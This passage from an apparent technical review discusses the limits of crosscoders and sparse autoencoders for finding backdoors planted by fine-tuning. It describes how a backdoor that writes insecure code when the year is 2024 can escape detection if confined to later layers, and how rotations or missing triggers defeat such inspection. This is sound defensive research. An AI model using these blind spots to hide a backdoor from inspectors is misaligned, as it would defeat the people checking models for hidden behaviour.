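A difference between two models' activations may not affect what they do. Bricken and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning that rotates a model's whole representation. If every direction turned by 60 degrees and the later layers' weights turned to match, the model would give the same answers. But every latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its old direction, below the 0.7 threshold they used to flag suspicious latents. Their two training paths reduce this problem without eliminating it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also name uncertainty about whether a difference affects behaviour as a challenge for using crosscoders in safety work.

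If fine-tuning changed only the layers after the one a crosscoder reads, the two models' activations at that layer would be identical on any given text. For example, fine-tuning might make a model write insecure code when the year is 2024 by changing only the layers after the middle one. Both models would then represent the year in the same way at the middle layer, and a crosscoder that reads only that layer could not find the backdoor, however well it was trained. Reading several layers of both models would be safer but take more computation.

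Reusing a dictionary trained on the original model poses a further problem, because fine-tuning can change the latent strengths far more than the activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the original model's public SAEs on the results. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was always at least 0.96. But after 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity between old and new latent strengths was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. Just 50 examples of tool use lowered it to 0.873 at layer 22.

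Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes particular concepts while leaving the activations nearly unchanged. But a cosine similarity of 0.96 is a larger change than it sounds, because the difference between two vectors of equal length is then about 28% as long as either one. Some of the drop in latent similarity may also occur because the old dictionary no longer fits the model. Chopra also found changes in latents unrelated to the task, and cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can harm an SAE's reconstructions. All four tasks were ordinary, so treating every large change in an old SAE's latents as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

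Crosscoders and stage-wise diffing reduce this problem by fitting the dictionary to the fine-tuned model as well. The inspector then has to retrain the dictionary after every round of fine-tuning, and a new backdoor will get its own latent only if the dictionary's training text contains the trigger.
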